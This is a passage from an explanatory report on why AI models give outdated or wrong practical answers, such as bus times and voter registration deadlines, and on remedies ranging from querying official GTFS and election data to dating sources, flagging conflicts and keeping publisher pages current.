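Santa Monica College did better with a chatbot that reads the college's own website, which staff update regularly. It answered most of the reporters' questions correctly, although at first it left out the campus wellbeing centre when asked about counselling. The Markup gives examples instead of error counts, so it is unclear how much the colleges' chatbots differ. The Los Angeles district plans to move to a system that reads both college websites and external ones. This should make its answers more current, but because it includes external sites, the system will again need a way to tell which pages are authoritative.

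### Looking the answer up in official data

For many practical facts, the assistant doesn't need to choose among web pages at all, because it can query the source of record. Many transit agencies publish their schedules in the General Transit Feed Specification (GTFS), a standard set of data files that trip planners read. To answer the student's question about the 676, a program would go through these steps:

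1. Find the trips on Route 676 that run towards Bridgwater Centre.
2. Keep those that run on Fridays and whose start and end dates include 2 October.
3. Check the list of exceptions for services added or removed on that date, such as on a holiday.
4. Find the earliest departure from St. Vital Centre and read off the time, along with the arrival time at the other end.

The second step, the test $t\in I$ from earlier, is a simple comparison of dates here, so the outgoing and incoming schedules can be in the same files without confusion. An expired file is also less dangerous than an expired web page, because once its end date has passed, the program finds no trips and the assistant can report that it has no schedule for that day. A companion format, GTFS Realtime, provides information about delays and cancellations for trips that are about to run.

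The assistant can still match "St. Vital Centre" to the wrong stop or direction and give an official, current time for another bus. A careless program could also misread GTFS conventions, under which a bus that leaves at 12:30 a.m. on Saturday may appear as 24:30 on Friday. A developer who downloads the files only once will miss later changes. Small ferry operators and private coach companies may not publish such data. None of the audits described earlier tested this approach on bus times, so the case for it is based only on how the data work.

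Some official tools work only through a form on a website. An assistant can link to the form or, if the operator allows it, fill it in. A polling place lookup tool needs the voter's home address, which some people would rather give to the election office than to an AI company.

The best-known attempt to supply assistants with official data involves elections. In the United States, thousands of state and local offices run elections, so somebody has to combine their information. Democracy Works (2026), a nonprofit, does this with help from election officials and monitors the rules for changes. OpenAI announced on 20 October 2026 that this information was available in ChatGPT, covering registration, deadlines and voting locations, with links to official sources.

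Anthropic uses the same nonprofit differently. Its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner on Claude.ai that directs voters to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service. The banner appears alongside Claude's answer but doesn't correct it, so a voter could see a wrong deadline next to a link to the right one. According to Bot Mutiny, researchers found Claude giving registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. The banner helps only voters who click on it, whereas looking up the deadline in a table would prevent that kind of mistake.

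Anthropic also tested whether Claude searched the web when asked about the midterms. Across more than 600 prompts, Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95% of the time. These rates are good, but they don't measure whether the answers were right.

It is also too early to judge the ChatGPT integration. OpenAI announced the launch in late October, so many of ChatGPT's answers in the October project may predate it.

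Democracy Works covers only jurisdictions with more than 5,000 people, so a school board election in a small town may be missing, and the web may have little about it either. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check* points out that these partnerships mainly cover procedures, and that information about candidates is harder to supply. This fits States United's results, in which lists of candidates were the most incomplete answers. The newsletter's author praises the partnerships but sits on the board of Democracy Works.

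Keeping official data available in an assistant depends on the AI company as well as the data provider. Perplexity opened an election hub in 2024 with data from Democracy Works and the Associated Press, but Bernard (2026) found in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that it was inactive in June 2026. If a company offers official data only during campaign season, people won't have it for local elections in other years.

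The choice of provider can be controversial. Stoll's *AI Giants Turn To George Soros-Funded Nonprofit For Election Information*, published in the conservative Daily Wire, attacks Democracy Works over its donors and its chief executive's political statements, but identifies no wrong deadline or polling place. The article shows that some voters may distrust correct information because of who supplies it. Links to the election office let voters check the answer without relying on the nonprofit. They also fit OpenAI's account, in which election officials have the final word on voting rules.

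### Changing how the assistant answers

When an assistant can't tell which page is right, it can still make its answer safer to use. The simplest way is to name the source and the date that matters. For a timetable, that is the date the schedule took effect, not the date of the page's last edit. Attributing 6:42 to the schedule from April 12 adds only a few words to the answer.

This helps only people who read the date and know what it implies. A poll reported by Anchor Change gives some reason to doubt that many users will. Of the voters who already used AI for political information, 59% trusted what it told them. Among those who had used it or might, 43% named checking claims as a purpose, and people who use an assistant for that are unlikely to check the assistant's own answers. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposals for showing where information comes from are untested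 on users.

An assistant can also point out that its sources disagree, but telling a model to do so seems to achieve little. Liu and colleagues asked three models to write short reports from conflicting web pages, and measured the share of each report's claims that some pages supported and others contradicted. A lower share means the report took better account of the disagreement.

| Instruction | GPT-5.4-Mini | GPT-5.4-Nano | Qwen3-32B |
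|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of conflict | 51.3% | 52.7% | 53.9% |
| Be cautious and hedge | 50.4% | 51.0% | 52.0% |
| Detailed rules for hedging | 50.2% | 51.2% | 55.8% |

The measure may be unfair to the detailed rules, which instruct the model to attribute statements. A sentence like "one site lists 6:42, another 6:57" can be split into two claims that each conflict with a page, even though the report as a whole is balanced.

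On TruthfulQA, showing gpt-oss-20b where its answer conflicted with the documents worked better than a general instruction to weigh the evidence. The model answered 82.6% of questions correctly from search results, and 83.9% with the general instruction. Accuracy reached 85.0% when Liu and colleagues checked the first answer against each document, gave the model the conflicts they found and asked it to answer again. Where there was a conflict, the second attempt corrected 64% of the wrong answers and made about 4% of the right ones wrong.

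One of the spoiled answers was about whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore. According to the benchmark, only importing and selling gum are illegal. The model had this right at first, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking documents said that chewing was illegal too. A model that detects a conflict still has to decide which side is right, and if it decides by counting documents, it will make the same mistake.

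The check also takes time, because it compares every claim with every document. In one run with a small Claude model it took nearly ten seconds per item, about as long as GOV.UK Chat takes to produce a whole answer. The check could be much quicker for a short practical answer, which contains only one or two claims. It would still find nothing wrong if the search had returned only the old timetable.

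The remaining option is to give no answer, or to refer the person elsewhere. Whether this is wise depends on the stakes. If $p$ is the chance that the answer is right, $C_w$ the cost of acting on a wrong one and $C_r$ the cost of looking elsewhere, the assistant should answer when

$$(1-p)\,C_w < C_r.$$

Suppose a wrong bus time delays a rider by 30 minutes and checking the agency's site takes 3. The assistant should then answer without checking if it is more than 90% sure. If missing a deadline is as bad as losing ten hours, it needs to be more than 99.5% sure. A page with only a 29% chance of still being current, like the five-month-old one described earlier, falls far short of both thresholds.

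The calculation assumes that the assistant has a reasonable estimate of $p$, but its confidence that it copied the page correctly doesn't provide that estimate. The calculation also doesn't account for people learning to skip referrals when every answer includes one. Giving the likely answer with its date and a link to the official page is often better than refusing, but the link should come first when missing a deadline can't be undone.

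### Changing the pages

Publishers can prevent much of the confusion by keeping their websites current. If a transit agency takes down last year's timetable, search engines and assistants don't have to recognise it as old. This also helps human readers, which is a reasonable answer to the complaint that public bodies shouldn't have to do unpaid work for AI companies. The Markup found that staff at Santa Monica College, where the chatbot's answers depend on the website, prioritise keeping the site current.

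But deleting a page doesn't remove copies on blogs or what models have already learned from it, and it can leave people with a dead link. A student at East Los Angeles College told The Markup about getting an error page on the college's site and turning to Reddit when the right page was hard to find. Redirecting the old address to the current timetable avoids the dead link.

Deletion can't be the whole solution, because Winnipeg's outgoing and incoming schedules overlap for two weeks each season. During that time, riders need the outgoing schedule for today's trip and the incoming one for a trip after the change, so the agency can't sensibly take either down. With four changes a year, the schedules would overlap for eight weeks, or about 15% of the time, and people are most likely to ask about the times during those weeks.

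During the overlap, an assistant has to use the dates to tell which schedule applies. The dates are best placed next to the departure times, since a program that extracts part of a page may drop a notice at the top. A line such as "Route 676, weekdays, September 6 to December 12, 2026" would let an assistant work out whether the row applies to a given trip. (The end date is made up.) If the agency doesn't yet know when the schedule will end, it can print the month of the next expected change. On the old page, "This schedule ended on September 5" is clearer than a starting date alone.

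Publishers can also add dates in a form that software reads directly. For example, a library could mark its holiday hours with the "validFrom" and "validThrough" fields from Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for labelling web content. But these labels help only if the search tool passes them on to the assistant. Until that is common, a plain sentence stating the dates beside the hours is safer.

Small organisations may not manage any of this reliably. A village campsite, for example, may have one volunteer who updates the website each spring. A single page showing this year's fees, the year they apply to and a working phone number would prevent most mistakes and leave fewer gaps in the information for a false page to fill.

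The table sets each remedy against the errors it can fix and those it leaves.

| Remedy | Can fix | Cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Weight pages by type of source | A blog that outranks the agency | An old page on the agency's own site |
| Estimate reliability from agreement | A source that is often wrong when independent sources are right | Several sites that copied one old page, or a fact that only one page covers |
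| Restrict the assistant to approved pages | Scam pages, jokes and unofficial copies | Outdated approved pages, and questions they don't cover |
| Query the source of record | Expired or invented times, fees and deadlines | The wrong stop, place or person, and bodies that publish no data |
| State the source and its date | An old or unofficial answer that the reader can recognise from the date or name | A page with no date, or a reader who doesn't check |
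| Flag conflicts | An old page retrieved alongside the current one | An old page retrieved alone |
| Refer or abstain | A wrong answer where the assistant knows its evidence is weak | A wrong answer that it has no reason to doubt |
| Remove or redirect old pages | The publisher's own expired pages | Copies elsewhere, stored knowledge and the weeks when two schedules overlap |
| Mark the dates when each page applies | Confusion between two schedules that are both online | Search tools that drop the dates, and changes nobody has announced |
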